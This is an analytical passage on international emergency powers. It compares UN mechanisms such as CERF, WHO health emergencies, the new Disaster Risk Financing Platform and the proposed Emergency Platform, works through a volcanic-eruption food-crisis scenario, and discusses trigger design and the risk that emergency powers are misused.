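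The newest of these arrangements is the Disaster Risk Financing Platform, which six UN agencies launched on 12 November 2026 at the climate talks in Antalya. The agencies want access to more than $3 billion by 2030 to protect 75 million people from climate shocks and natural hazards, according to FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026).

The agencies arrange money before a disaster, partly by buying insurance, so that they can act on a warning without first appealing to donors. OCHA and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, have taken out policies with help from specialists at the World Food Programme (WFP). Global Issues' *New platform aims to get money moving before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that WFP had helped secure nearly $211 million of such finance in 2026. Money arranged in advance still makes up less than 2 per cent of humanitarian funding.

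Like the Emergency Platform, the new platform is meant to make responses faster and more predictable, but it leaves out the part that governments argued about. Each agency keeps its operational independence, and the Secretary-General gains no role in a crisis.

| Arrangement | Who triggers it | Test | What follows automatically | Money released | Consent of the affected state | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
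| Emergency Relief Coordinator (1991) | The Coordinator, usually after a request | An emergency needs a coordinated response | A joint appeal within a week | None directly | Needed for relief | Relief gives way to reconstruction |
| CERF grants (2005) | The Coordinator | Urgent, life-saving need | Nothing, except under plans tied to forecasts | Normally up to $30 million per sudden crisis | Not needed to approve a grant | Agencies use rapid grants within six months |
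| WHO health emergency (2005, amended 2024) | The Director-General | Disease threatens other countries | Non-binding recommendations | None directly | Not needed to declare; needed for help in the country | Advice lapses after three months unless renewed |
| AI panel (2025) | Nobody | None | Nothing | None | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Disaster Risk Financing Platform (2026) | Each agency, under its own arrangements | Terms of each policy or plan | Depends on the policy or plan | Aim of over $3 billion by 2030 | No change to existing rules | With each policy or plan |
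| Emergency Platform (proposed 2023) | The Secretary-General, after consultation | Four factors, no thresholds | A task team and a forum of governments, agencies, banks and others | No new money | Not needed to convene; participation voluntary | When the Secretary-General decides |

### What the accepted powers share

Advisory status, the need for consent and a narrow remit could each explain why states accepted some of these powers, but not all of them. WHO's declarations are advisory, but CERF gives out money. Relief requires the affected country's consent, but a health declaration does not. The Coordinator's remit is broad, covering food, shelter and medical care in emergencies from droughts to civil wars. The proposed Emergency Platform was voluntary, so it would also have met some of these conditions.

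States probably accepted these powers more readily than Guterres's proposed Emergency Platform because each official who holds them mostly uses the resources of one organisation or fund. The Director-General speaks for WHO, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator spends money that donors have already given for relief. Guterres wanted to draw on the staff, money and attention of organisations that did not answer to him. The accepted powers also have clearer limits. For example, WHO's advice expires after three months, whereas he could have extended a Platform indefinitely.

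Timing may also matter. States created the Emergency Relief Coordinator after the Kurdish crisis and rewrote the International Health Regulations after SARS, whereas the Emergency Platform was for crises that had not yet happened.

This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and at least two treaties do not fit it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. States thus accepted a standing power that is binding and intrusive, but another government has to trigger it, and none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

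The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 gives it the right to intervene in a member state, without that state's consent, over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. This power is far more intrusive than anything Guterres proposed, and it came from a region known for defending sovereignty. However, the decision to intervene belongs to the Union's assembly of heads of state. Both treaties suggest that governments will accept strong powers if governments decide when to use them, but only weak ones if an official decides.

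### An eruption that cuts harvests for two years

Suppose a volcano in Indonesia erupts on 1 March and throws enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to dim sunlight worldwide, and the global grain harvest falls by a tenth for two years. Tambora's eruption in 1815 dimmed sunlight in this way, and crops failed in Europe and North America the following summer. *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare* (2022), by the volcanic risk researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, puts the chance of an eruption on Tambora's scale this century at about one in six.

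Specialised centres would start tracking the volcanic ash and warning airlines within hours, under rules that governments agreed long ago. Indonesia would lead the rescue. If it asked for help, the Coordinator could commit up to $30 million, perhaps within a day, and the UN would issue an appeal within a week.

All of that deals with the damage near the volcano. The harvest problem would affect almost every country, but most people would not go hungry until months later. The Coordinator has a duty to pass early warnings to governments and could do so in March. CERF could help agencies prepare. WHO's Director-General could not declare an emergency over a food shortage, because the test requires a disease that spreads between countries.

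The existing funds could cover only a small part of such a shortfall. The world grows nearly 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, so losing a tenth would leave a shortfall of about 300 million tonnes. At $250 a tonne, before any rise in prices, CERF's full annual target of $1 billion would buy 4 million tonnes, or little more than 1 per cent of one year's shortfall. The new insurance platform's $3 billion would buy 4 per cent, if it had the money by then. Insurers would also face claims from many countries at once, the situation they are least able to cover.

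There might still be enough grain. Governments and traders hold roughly 900 million tonnes in stock, about half of it in China, against a shortfall of 600 million over the two years. But exporters might keep their grain at home. Each government has a reason to ban exports if it expects others to, and trade rules allow temporary bans to prevent critical food shortages. Bans could begin in the first month, long before the harvest failed.

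After the food price rises of 2007 to 2011, the Group of 20 set up the Agricultural Market Information System, which publishes figures on crops and stocks and can bring together senior officials from the main producing and trading countries. Most poor countries that depend on imports are not members. The Secretary-General could alert the Security Council or form a crisis group, as Guterres did within four weeks in both 2022 and 2026.

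This is among the better cases for an Emergency Platform, which might have saved two or three weeks of the 30 days. That would hardly matter in many crises, but here farmers in the northern hemisphere would be deciding in March and April what to plant, and some could switch to hardier crops. A roster could supply climate scientists and crop experts immediately. Importers would sit in the same forum as exporters and lenders, and a public promise by several large exporters to keep selling might prevent the first export ban.

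It would still have had no grain, and no power over a government that chose to close its ports. The Secretary-General would also have had to act on uncertain forecasts. In January 2022 an undersea volcano near Tonga produced one of the largest explosions ever recorded but released too little sulphur to cool the world much. If the UN had announced a coming food crisis that week, the announcement could have set off hoarding. Basing the trigger on satellite measurements of sulphur, rather than on the size of the explosion, would have avoided a false alarm.

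### Proposals for triggers and delegation

Scholars of catastrophic risk disagree about how much power international bodies need. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends giving WHO more money and powers, and creating a power to investigate suspected breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention. Each proposal would strengthen a body that works in a single field, so both resemble what states have accepted before.

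Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, goes much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He considers a future technology that would let small groups easily cause mass destruction. He argues that civilisation might then survive only with extremely effective policing and a global authority that could overcome governments' failure to cooperate. His argument applies only if such a technology is developed, and he acknowledges that these powers could serve a tyranny.

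In *Dull Disasters?* (2016), the economists Daniel Clarke and Stefan Dercon argue that governments should decide before a disaster who will get help, on what evidence, and who will pay, because bargaining afterwards wastes time and rewards whoever attracts the most attention. CERF's plans for floods and droughts take this approach.

Fixed rules can also prevent or delay help in an emergency. In 2017 the World Bank launched a pandemic insurance scheme that paid out only when an outbreak met set conditions on deaths, spread and duration. The insurance did not pay for the second largest Ebola epidemic ever, which began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, because too few people died in other countries. It paid about $196 million for Covid-19 in late April 2020, almost three months after WHO declared an international emergency. The Bank did not renew the scheme.

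A trigger's sensitivity should depend on what it sets off. If a false alarm costs C and an early response to a real crisis prevents harm worth B, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real crisis is above C divided by B. Calling a meeting might cost $10 million and prevent $10 billion of harm, so any chance above one in a thousand would justify it. Closing borders costs far more, so it needs stronger evidence. This favours several levels of alarm, with cheap measures first. Governments considered a level below a full emergency during the talks on the health regulations, but adopted only the higher one.

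### The case against standing powers

False alarms waste money, and people who have heard one may ignore the next, which lowers B in the calculation above. WHO declared an emergency over a new influenza in April 2009, and governments bought large quantities of vaccine for a pandemic that proved milder than they had feared. The next year, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. A review for WHO found no evidence of misconduct.

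Raising an alarm can also harm the country that does it. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days, against WHO's advice. A more powerful alarm gives governments more reason to hide an outbreak.

Most evidence on the misuse of emergency powers concerns national governments. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency provisions in constitutions around the world. They found that more people died in natural disasters of a given severity where constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. This is a correlation, and it applies only partly to the UN, which has no police and cannot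 jail its critics. But a national leader could cite a UN declaration to justify a crackdown at home.

Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) examines crises at the Security Council, WHO and the European Union. It finds that powers claimed in an emergency are sometimes cut back and sometimes become permanent, as WHO's did after SARS. Governments that feared the Secretariat would gain lasting power therefore had some precedent for their concern.

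A time limit is the usual check on emergency powers. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes that a national emergency should lapse unless legislators renew it every two months, by majorities that rise to 80 per cent. The General Assembly could not easily copy those figures, because the Charter requires either a simple majority or two thirds of the states voting. But the Pact for the Future could have let the Secretary-General convene an emergency platform alone for two months, with a simple majority required for the first renewal and two thirds for each one after that. If all 193 members voted, 65 governments could have ended the platform at the second renewal or later by voting against it.
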